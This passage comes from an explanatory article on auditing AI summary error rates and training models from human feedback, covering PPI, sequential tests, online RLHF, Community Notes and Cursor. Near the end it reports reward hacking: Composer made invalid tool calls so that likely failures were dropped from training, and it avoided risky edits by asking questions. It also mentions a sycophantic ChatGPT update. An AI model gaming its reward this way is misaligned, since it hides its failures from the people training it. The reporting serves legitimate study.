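| 400 low-confidence | 80 | No estimate possible |
| 200 from each group | 42 | 1.4 points |
| 124 low-confidence, 276 high-confidence | 28 | 1.3 points |
| 400 at random from all 10,000 | 12 | 1.6 points |

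The split of 124 and 276 gives the smallest margin of error. It comes from Neyman allocation, a standard rule in survey statistics that samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its answers. But it's only slightly more precise than an even split and finds a third fewer errors, so a service that wants both a precise estimate and more errors found would probably choose the even split.

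*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) describes a similar real case involving English translations of Pali texts. The researchers oversampled risky translations, and 6.9% of the 3,000 in the sample had major errors. After weighting, the estimate for all 46,479 translations was 2.9%, with a range of 2.3% to 3.5%. Reviewing the riskiest fifth would have caught only about 40% of the major errors. A panel of language models judged the translations, so these figures may differ from what human judges would find.

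### Correcting for workers' mistakes

The 2.9% is the rate at which workers flag summaries, and workers make mistakes. Let $t$ be the share of bad summaries that they flag, $f$ the share of good summaries that they flag, and $\theta$ the true error rate. Flags come from both kinds of summary, so

$$\text{flag rate} = t\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

Solving this for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

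$$\theta = \frac{\text{flag rate} - f}{t - f}$$

Researchers now use this correction for model judges, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, but it applies equally to human judges. If workers flag 90% of bad summaries and 1% of good ones, an estimated error rate of 2.9% becomes (2.9% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or about 2.1%. The correction effectively treats both flags in the high-confidence group as false, because workers with a 1% false-flag rate would, on average, flag two out of 200 good summaries.

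If workers instead flag 3% of good summaries, the formula gives an impossible error rate of −0.1%, because false flags alone would be expected to produce a flag rate of about 3%, slightly more than the audit found. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a judge is poor at telling good outputs from bad, which makes $t - f$ small. The workers here tell them apart well, but errors are so rare that even a few false flags can outnumber the correct ones.

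More check questions wouldn't easily solve this. If workers wrongly flag five of 500 good summaries used as check questions, their true false-flag rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The corrected error rate could then range from 2.9% down to 0.7%, even before counting the sampling error. The correction therefore can't measure rare errors unless the service knows the false-flag rate very precisely and that rate is far below the error rate.

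A better approach is to reduce the false flags. An editor could recheck the 42 flagged summaries, which is much less work than rereading all 400, and then divide the confirmed rate by 90% to allow for the errors that workers missed. The service could also use the majority judgement of three workers. This would cut a 3% false-flag rate to about 0.3%, though the reduction would be smaller if workers tend to make the same mistakes.

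### Combining a few human judgements with many model judgements

A language model can judge all 10,000 summaries, but its verdicts may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed a way to use such verdicts without trusting them in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The method takes the model's average verdict over the whole output and corrects it by the average difference between the model and people on a random sample. With model verdicts $f$ on $N$ summaries and human verdicts $Y$ on a random $n$ of them, the estimate is

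$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_j)-Y_j\bigr)$$

For example, suppose a model judge flags 240 of the 10,000 summaries, or 2.4%. In a random sample of 400, it flags nine and workers flag eight, so it flags 0.25 points more than they do. The corrected estimate is 2.15%. The 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of } (f-Y)}{n}+\frac{\text{variance of } f}{N}}$$

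Since $N$ is large, the margin depends mainly on how often the model and the workers disagree. Suppose they agree on seven of the flagged summaries and so disagree on three of the 400. The margin is then 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 from the workers' judgements alone. Without the model, the service would need about 930 human judgements to get the same margin.

A less accurate judge can make the estimate worse. Suppose another model flags 18 of the 400 summaries, including seven of the eight that workers flagged. It agrees with the workers on 97% of the summaries, but the margin of error still rises to 1.7 points, because the model disagrees with them on 12 summaries, more than the eight in which they found an error.

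*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this problem by multiplying the model's verdicts by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_j-\lambda f(X_j)\bigr)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased. The weight affects only the precision, and the data can be used to choose a good weight.

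| Method, with 400 human judgements | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Workers only | 2.0% | 1.4 points |
| Workers and the accurate judge | 2.15% | 0.9 points |
| Workers and the less accurate judge | 2.0% | 1.7 points |
| The same judge with a weight of 0.4 | 2.0% | 1.1 points |

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested the original method on six scientific datasets. It needed 189 human classifications to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, while the classical method needed 449. It needed 316 laboratory results instead of 799 for a question about protein structure. The reduction was only about 15% for gene expression and 16% for health insurance. Using the predictions alone gave a range that missed the true value in all six datasets.

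Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, this kind of correction can save at most half of the human judgements. The summary service gets 98% of its summaries right, so a judge would have to be right more than 98% of the time to save more than half. Only the more accurate judge in the example (99.25%) is. A service that uses the same model to write and judge its summaries shouldn't expect to save more than half of the human judgements.

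Some judges are far worse than either of these. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examines a deployed system that turns questions into database queries. Its model judge agreed with people hardly more than chance would produce, with a kappa of 0.04 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A different model reached 0.72. The paper's two authors supplied the human verdicts themselves, and the main comparison between models used only 96 cases, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. With a judge like the original one, the best weight would be close to zero, so the service would still get a valid estimate but would save almost nothing.

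### Choosing queries while keeping the estimate valid

In prediction-powered inference, the summaries that people judge are a plain random sample. Active statistical inference also uses the model to decide which ones they see. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each summary its own probability $\pi(X_i)$ of going to a worker. Their estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(X_i) + \bigl(Y_i-f(X_i)\bigr)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)}\right)$$

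where $\xi_i$ is 1 if a worker judges the summary and 0 if not. Each summary starts with the model's verdict. If a worker judges it, the system adds the difference between the two verdicts, multiplied by the number of summaries that this one represents. Summaries that are more likely to be picked count for less, so the estimate remains unbiased.

The margin is smallest when each summary's probability is proportional to the expected size of the model's mistake:

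$$\pi(x) \propto \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f(X))^2 \mid X=x\bigr]}$$

Nobody knows this quantity in advance, so Zrnic and Candès estimate it. For yes-or-no verdicts, they use $2\min(p, 1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability that the summary is bad. A summary with a 50% chance of being bad is therefore 50 times as likely to go to a worker as one with a 1% chance. Unlike the rule for catching errors, this rule doesn't account for how much harm an error would do, and it rarely sends workers a summary that the model rates as almost certainly bad.

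Overconfidence is dangerous here too. Suppose the model is so sure of a summary that it has only a one-in-1,000 chance of selection, but the system happens to pick it and the worker finds an error. That one answer counts as 1,000 summaries and raises the estimated error rate by 10 points. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with uniform sampling:

$$\pi^{(\tau)}(x) = (1-\tau)\,\pi(x) + \tau\,\frac{n}{N}$$

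With $\tau$ = 0.5 and a budget of 400 judgements, every summary has at least a 2% chance of selection, so no single judgement can count as more than 50 summaries, or half a percentage point of the estimated error rate.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a survey about how people viewed Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's political messaging after the 2020 election. Compared with classical sampling, it needed over 85% fewer answers to estimate approval of Biden's messaging and over 70% fewer for Trump's. Most of this reduction came from using predictions at all, since the method needed about 25% fewer answers than prediction-powered inference. On census data about age and income, choosing the queries reduced the number needed by over 60% compared with prediction-powered inference.

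These results depended on a good model. When Zrnic and Candès trained the model on ten survey answers and then left it unchanged, choosing queries could do worse than random sampling. Retraining it after every 100 new answers solved the problem and saved 30% to 35% compared with random sampling. Later work has tried to make the method less fragile. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) confirms that poor uncertainty scores can lead to noisy estimates and wide margins of error. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) learn a smooth selection rule from data instead of relying directly on the model's uncertainty.

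### Detecting a change without false alarms

The error rate can change even if the model that writes the summaries stays the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other parts of a deployed system that can drift, including the users' prompts, the tools and documents the model uses, and its refusal policy.

A simple check would compare each day's judgements with the normal error rate. On an ordinary day, people judge 100 of the service's summaries and find two serious errors on average. The check could raise an alarm on any day with five or more, which happens by chance on about 5% of days. The chance of at least one false alarm in a month is then 79%, even though a 5% false alarm rate seems acceptable for a single test. The check also isn't very sensitive, since it would raise an alarm on only 37% of days if the error rate doubled to 4%.

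According to *Who Drifted* (2026), the usual industry practice is to repeat an ordinary significance test at the 5% level each time a new observation arrives. The 5% false alarm rate holds only if the tester fixes the sample size beforehand and tests once, so checking more often makes a false alarm more likely.

Sequential tests let the service check after every judgement. One kind works like a series of bets. The system starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the error rate is above its normal level $\delta$. After $n$ judgements, its wealth is

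$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(Z_i-\delta)\bigr)$$

where $Z_i$ is 1 for a bad summary and 0 for a good one, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, which the system must set before it sees the answer. With $\delta$ = 2% and $\lambda$ = 1.02, each bad summary doubles the wealth and each good one reduces it by about 2%. If the error rate really is 2%, these gains and losses balance, so the system can't expect to make money. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. The service can therefore raise an alarm at 20 and keep its false-alarm rate at 5% for the whole test.

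If the error rate doubles to 4%, the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 380 judgements, or about four days. If it rises to 10%, 60 judgements are enough. However, the wealth tends to shrink while the error rate is normal, so a test that has been running for months would be slow to detect a change. The service could start a new test each week. The 5% limit would then apply to each week's test separately, so the service would get at most two or three false alarms a year on average, compared with about 19 from the daily test.

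The same idea can produce a confidence sequence, a running range for the error rate that has a 95% chance of containing the true value throughout. A service can therefore stop paying for judgements as soon as its estimate is precise enough. Darling and Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967, as *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) notes.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines confidence sequences with model judges. After the model judges assess an item, the system decides at random whether to request a human judgement, with a higher probability where human answers are harder to predict. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, it needed about 870 human judgements to narrow the range to 10 points, while the best competing method needed about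 1,100. The guarantee rests on the random human checks, so it doesn't require the model judges to be accurate, unbiased or independent of one another. But a range of 10 points is far too wide for a service with a 2% error rate.

When a monitoring system uses a model as its judge, the judge can change too. If an update from the provider makes the judge stricter, it could flag more summaries even though they are as good as before. *Who Drifted* proposes regularly having the current judge rescore a fixed set of items that people have already judged. Those items never change, so if the judge starts to disagree with the stored human verdicts more often, the judge must have changed.

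### Testing a new version

The service also has to check whether an update has made its summaries better or worse. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents a betting test for this, called SOLD. The test collects one human judgement at a time, uses a model judge to choose the next question and correct the estimate, and stops once there is enough evidence that accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a set tolerance.

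The experiment replayed past updates to language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge, and the official answers replaced human experts. The table shows how many answers other selection methods needed compared with SOLD, all using the same betting test.

| Selection method | Answers needed, relative to SOLD |
|---|---|
| Random, with the judge's correction | 1.36 times |
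| Random, without the judge | 5.41 times |
| Neyman allocation, with the judge's correction | 9.47 times |

No method reached a wrong decision in any run. Neyman allocation's poor result is surprising because it gives the smallest margin for a fixed number of judgements. In one simulated case, the number of answers it needed rose as the judge improved, from 1,426 with a 93.3% accurate judge to 2,743 with a 99.9% accurate one.

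Neyman allocation makes a betting test's wealth grow slowly because the test must never be able to lose more than it has. Under this allocation, people are rarely asked about outputs on which the judge is confident, so an unexpected answer there would carry a large weight. The bets must always be small enough to cover that loss, even if no such answer ever comes. SOLD avoids this by asking about each output with a probability at least proportional to how far the answer could fall below the judge's prediction.

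For the summary service, the more useful result is that random selection did well once it had the judge's correction. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) also found in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that uniform sampling could compete with active selection. Exam questions have clear answers and the judge was very accurate, so the savings on summaries may differ. But a random sample with a good model judge is easy to run and audit, and probably gives the service most of the available benefit.

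*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested a related method on a question-answering model. After a set point, the researchers began adding questions that the model couldn't answer. Combining another model's verdicts with a few human ones triggered alarms much earlier, and false alarms stayed below the 15% target. A gradual decline in a real service might be harder to detect than this simulated change.

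### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures, such as a summary that names the victim of a crime as the culprit, matter even if they are extremely rare. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen summaries contain no failures is $(1-p)^n$. This equals 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so $n$ judgements that find no failures are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about $3/n$.

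If workers judge 400 summaries and find no failures of this kind, the true rate could still be 0.75%, or 75 summaries a day. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the service would need 300,000 judgements with no failures. Collecting them on its budget of 300 answers a day would take 1,000 days, even with one worker per summary, and the model would have to stay the same throughout. If workers wrongly flagged 1% of good summaries, someone would also have to recheck 3,000 false flags.

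Checking only the riskiest summaries may find failures sooner, but finding none there would not show how often the others fail. If the service used a model judge, it would still need human judgements to measure how often the judge misses these failures.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict rare failures from a small sample of queries. For each query, the researchers estimated how often the model would produce a bad output if it answered many times, rather than recording only whether it produced one. They found that the risk of the most dangerous queries followed a power law as the number of queries grew, which let them extrapolate to larger numbers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

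Such a forecast could warn a service that a failure is likely once it has many more users. But it depends on the pattern continuing beyond the data, and an error of a factor of ten could mean expecting one bad summary a day and getting ten. If the service can recognise the type of summary in which a rare failure would do harm, checking every summary of that type is more reliable than estimating the failure rate. For example, if 60 summaries a day accuse a named person of a crime, three workers could read each one, using 180 of the day's 300 answers.

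## Improving from the answers

Judgements used to measure an error rate can also help lower it. Once workers confirm that the Millbrook summary wrongly attributed the baker's warning to Councillor Reeve, the service can use their answer in several ways.

When a person finds a mistake in one of the 10,000 summaries a system writes in a day, the quickest response is to correct that summary. This takes minutes but leaves the other 9,999 unchanged. Someone also has to check the correction, because it can introduce a new mistake.

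The service can also add the case to the model's instructions, or store it and retrieve it when a similar article arrives. This could help with the next council report, and an operator can delete the example if it does harm. But space in the instructions is limited, and the model may learn to be careful with councillors without becoming more careful with quotations.

Retraining the model on corrected summaries can correct a recurring error across all articles, but this takes many corrections. If the service checks its 100 riskiest summaries each day and 20 of them have errors, it will need 1,000 days to collect 20,000 corrections, the number Hancock and colleagues added in one chatbot experiment.

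Finally, the service can use RLHF, training a reward model on workers' comparisons and then training the summarising model (the "policy") to score well.

Whichever it chooses, the service should test the new version on summaries written after the change, because a model will probably do better on an audit sample it has trained on than on anything else.

### One round of online RLHF

Offline RLHF collects its comparisons once. Online RLHF collects new ones from each new version of the model. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes doing this in large batches, because updating a language model after every answer would be too expensive. If the summary service spent all 300 of its daily answers on comparisons for a week, one round would go like this:

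1. The program draws 2,100 articles at random.
2. The current model writes two summaries of each article.
3. For each article, one worker reads it and picks the better summary.
4. The program retrains the reward model on the old and new comparisons.
5. The program trains the policy to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.
6. The operator tests the new policy on a fresh random sample and, if it is better, puts it into service. The next round uses its summaries.

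In step 4, the program adjusts the reward model to reduce its loss on each comparison. If a worker preferred summary A to summary B, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\bigr)$$

This is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when A is ahead by 2, and 2.13 when B is ahead by 2. In step 5, the program usually maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

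The KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

The reward model needs new judgements because it learned from summaries that the old policy wrote. Suppose the old policy rarely used the word "reportedly", and workers liked the few cautious summaries in which it did. The reward model may then give higher scores to summaries containing the word, and the new policy may put it in every sentence. No worker has compared such summaries, so the score goes uncorrected until the next round. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the general problem, which is that the first model's outputs mostly earn low rewards, so the reward model becomes unreliable at the high rewards that training later reaches. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) likewise attributes the benefit of online data to exploring new outputs, which leaves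 fewer outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on.

Early evidence supports collecting answers throughout training. The Pong agents that rallied endlessly had learned only from simulated answers collected at the start. In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues asked questions throughout training, but less often as it went on, so that the reward model started well and could still adapt to new behaviour.

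*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic tried the online method on a language assistant. About once a week, the researchers retrained the reward model and the assistant, then had crowdworkers talk to the new version and choose between its replies. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistants to those trained on a fixed set of comparisons. The new conversations also contained more high-quality replies than the fixed set. The extra data could also explain the preference, so Bai and colleagues ran another experiment that held the amount of data constant, and they present the result as further support for the online method. Because crowdworkers supplied both the training data and the final verdict, the result shows that fresh judgements made the assistant better at pleasing crowdworkers,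 but not necessarily more accurate.

### AI writers on Community Notes

The social network X runs one of the largest public loops of this kind. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. To test this, the scoring algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$, in the form given by Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*:

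$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how generously the user rates. The last term measures how well the user's viewpoint matches the note's. If only one side likes a note, that term explains its good ratings, and the note's own score, $i_n$, stays low. The score rises when both sides like the note, because viewpoint can't explain those ratings.

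Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to submit notes, though only people rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the most active one, the Community Writer, which their own team at X's operator, SpaceXAI, runs. It uses ratings in several ways:

- It checks for new ratings every 60 seconds and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.
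- It tries to write a better note one hour and three hours after the first, if the first has not yet succeeded.
- Before submitting a draft, it compares the draft with its 100 latest successful notes and 100 latest failures, to avoid repeating a mistake.
- One of its two writing models is a version of the language model Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. Another customised Grok predicts whether a draft will succeed.

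In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using 22% of the volunteers' ratings. That share is low partly because deleted notes stop collecting ratings. Helpful notes per day from all writers, human and AI, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. These figures measure the whole system, so they don't show how much it gained by learning from ratings. The team also paused updates to its models during the four weeks of measurement, so the June figures can't show an improvement from training.

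Users, the system and the volunteers all influence what gets judged. Users' requests and replies determine which posts the AI writers receive. The Community Writer then uses a model to predict which posts will end up with a helpful note and skips many of the others. The largest feed covered 73.4% of the posts on which people had written helpful notes, but only 55.8% remained after this filtering. The system therefore gets no judgements on many posts where a note would have been welcome. These gaps are visible because people can still write notes on any post, and 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal. The summary service has no outside writers, so it relies only on its random checks.

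A note's final status is also a poor training signal on its own, because it depends on when the note arrives as well as how good it is. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and the advantage shrank towards both extremes. But 13% of the AI notes achieved helpful status, compared with 18% of the human ones. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22 against 51), and the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

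Li and colleagues, who include members of the Community Notes team, propose a training method that avoids some of this. A reward model would predict how different kinds of user would rate a note, and the program would calculate $i_n$ from those predictions and use it as the reward. The researchers warn that a note-writing model trained this way could learn to produce persuasive but wrong notes, or bland ones that offend nobody.

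### Revising one note at a time

In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, which use human feedback to revise individual notes. Grok drafts a note when an experienced volunteer flags a post. Volunteers rate the draft and can suggest changes, and the system decides whether to write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions and 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

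Final versions of collaborative notes scored significantly higher than first drafts, although many notes got worse before they got better. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes achieved helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people. One likely cause is a shortage of ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while the median AI note had 12 and the median human note had 23. Each revision is a new note that starts with no ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. The posts that received collaborative notes may also have been less popular or harder to write notes for, since about three-quarters of them had no other note.

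Asking for new judgements after every small edit can use them up faster than people provide them. De and colleagues suggest carrying earlier ratings forward, using people who rated both versions to estimate how everyone else's opinion would have changed. If a correction changes only one name, the summary service could take a simpler approach and ask a worker about the changed sentence, keeping the earlier judgements of the rest.

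### Coding assistants that learn from their users

The code editor Cursor retrains its models several times a day on what users do. Its Tab model suggests the next edit, which the user can accept or ignore. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

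$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor updates the model using the policy gradient, which estimates how a small change to the model's parameters $\theta$ would change its average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a\mid s,\theta)\, R(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the suggestion and $R$ is the reward. The average must be taken over suggestions made by the current model, so after each update Cursor needs to release the new version and collect new responses, even though it has no separate reward model that could go out of date.

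In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent.

| | Tab | Composer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Users accept or reject suggestions | Users' responses to the agent's work |
| Update interval | 1.5 to 2 hours | As little as 5 hours |
| Reported gain | 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate | 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups |
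| What determined which outputs users judged | The model, by choosing when to make a suggestion | Users' tasks, and the model's choice of whether to edit |

Both sets of figures come from Cursor. If Tab makes 21% fewer suggestions and their acceptance rate is 28% higher, users accept only about 1% more suggestions in total. Tab therefore improved mainly by withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, which is useful. Composer's gains are better evidence of cause and effect because they come from an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. However, the gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

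Users also accept or reject edits without being asked to judge their quality. A programmer may keep an edit because it works, or because its fault hasn't shown up yet. And when Tab makes no suggestion, Cursor doesn't learn whether the user would have accepted one, so it has little evidence when the model has become too cautious.

Composer learned two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward. The summary service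 could create the same incentives if it dropped unjudged summaries from training or rewarded the model only for published ones.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to fool real users who are trying to get work done. This is plausible for faults that users notice, but much less so for a subtle bug or a misattributed quotation that reads well. GitHub took a different approach to refining the model behind Copilot's edit suggestions. It designed a grader to judge edits and trained the model against it, which let GitHub use a great deal of unlabelled code. Training against a grader doesn't require waiting for users' responses, but the grader is another imperfect substitute for their judgement.

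### When predicted approval rises and real approval falls

If a system trains hard enough against an imperfect reward, it eventually finds outputs that the reward model scores highly but people don't like. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Repeated human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, optimised answers against the smaller models, and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

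The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula applies when the model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. The second applies to reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data.

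The KL divergence for the first method is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the curve is easy to calculate. The table uses the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Summaries written per article | $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. In this example, picking the best of 60,000 summaries helps readers about as much as picking the best of four. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, so its fit is less likely to be luck.

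Random error in the reward model explains only part of the gap between its scores and true quality. If half the variation in scores is noise, a summary that scores 2 points above average will typically be only 1 point better than average. Under simple assumptions about the noise, though, true quality would still rise with the score. For quality to fall, the reward model must make systematic errors on the unusual outputs that score highest.

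Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The summary service's weekly batch of 2,100 would barely exceed that, and its workers would make mistakes, whereas the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent. Penalising KL divergence didn't measurably improve the policy's gold score at a given distance from its starting point. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

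Bai and colleagues saw a related effect with reward models trained on human comparisons. They trained one on each half of their data, then trained a policy against the first and scored it with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's were higher. The problem also occurs in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 is the judge.

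Two works from 2026 try to predict how far optimisation can safely go. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the number of comparisons to the formula, which could help a developer decide whether to buy more judgements or train less. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's experiments, but the judgements again came from a model instead of people.

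Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use human ratings. Several people rate each item in a sample, and the method forecasts how much human-rated quality will change as a program favours items with high reward scores. For a KL divergence of $K$, the forecast is

$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{K} + BK$$

Here $A$ measures how closely the reward follows human ratings, and $B$ is a correction that depends largely on how good the items with extreme scores are. A negative $B$ means the gains are starting to level off. If $A$ is 0.5 and $B$ is −0.4, a $K$ of 0.10 should raise the average rating by about 0.12 points. In Choi and colleagues' example, a developer uses 300 rated items to decide whether to generate 1,000 new candidates and optimise them against a reward model.

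In tests on summaries, translations and stories, this forecast was more accurate than one that used $A$ alone or one based on how consistent the raters were. But the tests only covered values of $K$ up to 0.10, and picking the better of two summaries already gives 0.19 by the formula for choosing the best of $n$. A developer can therefore use the method to decide whether gentle optimisation is worthwhile, but not to predict where human approval will start to fall. Training a real model produced about half the gain that the idealised calculation gave, as measured by a reward model.

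The safest check for the summary service is to compare the reward model's scores with fresh human judgements after every round. If the scores keep rising but the human judgements don't improve, the service should stop training and collect new comparisons. It also needs judges who check accuracy, since people can also reward the wrong thing, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users.

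### Careless and hostile feedback

Training can allow for a certain amount of carelessness. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which changes the predicted probability of preferring A to

$$0.9\,\sigma\bigl(r(A)-r(B)\bigr) + 0.05$$

If the reward model scores A 8 points higher than B and a worker clicks B by accident, the loss under the ordinary formula is 8.0, so this one mistake could distort the model. The adjustment reduces the loss to 3.0. This helps with occasional random errors, but not with people who give the same wrong answer on purpose.

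Open systems attract people who want to skew the results, because their answers can change what everyone else sees. A politician's supporters might report every accurate summary of a critical article as false. X's scoring formula offers some protection, because its viewpoint term absorbs much of the effect when a group with one viewpoint votes together. But De and colleagues cite research showing that biased raters can manipulate Community Notes. X also scores the people who request notes by how their earlier requests turned out, and uses those scores to help decide which posts to send to AI writers.

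Written suggestions are harder to filter than votes. In Collaborative Notes, 48.8% of suggestions had neither a supporting link nor a checkable claim. Some objected to AI writing notes at all. The language model that selects suggestions adopted 37.7% of those that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a moral or personal opinion. Revisions improved less when they used suggestions from politically extreme raters, and more when the suggestions came from very active raters.

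This filter may also discard useful advice. The model favoured suggestions with checkable evidence, but among those it adopted, checkable ones did not lead to significantly larger improvements. The model rarely adopted comments on whether a post needed a note at all, but when it did, some of the largest improvements followed. This evidence comes from only 285 revisions, and the few such comments it adopted may have been unusually good. De and colleagues recommend choosing suggestions partly by how well similar ones have worked before. That would also make the system rely less on a language model to judge criticism of model-written drafts.

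Community Notes lets users nominate posts but leaves the verdict on each note to raters from across the political divide. The summary service could similarly let users report summaries but leave the verdict to paid workers. Suppose 100 coordinated accounts each report 20 sound summaries as false. If the service trained on reports directly, it would learn from 2,000 false complaints. If it instead sent at most 20 reported summaries a day to the workers, the attack would cost it up to $30 a day and use up some checks that could have gone to other summaries. The workers would find the reported summaries sound, and the service could then give less weight to later reports from those accounts.

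## Whether a system can be trusted to arrange its own assessment

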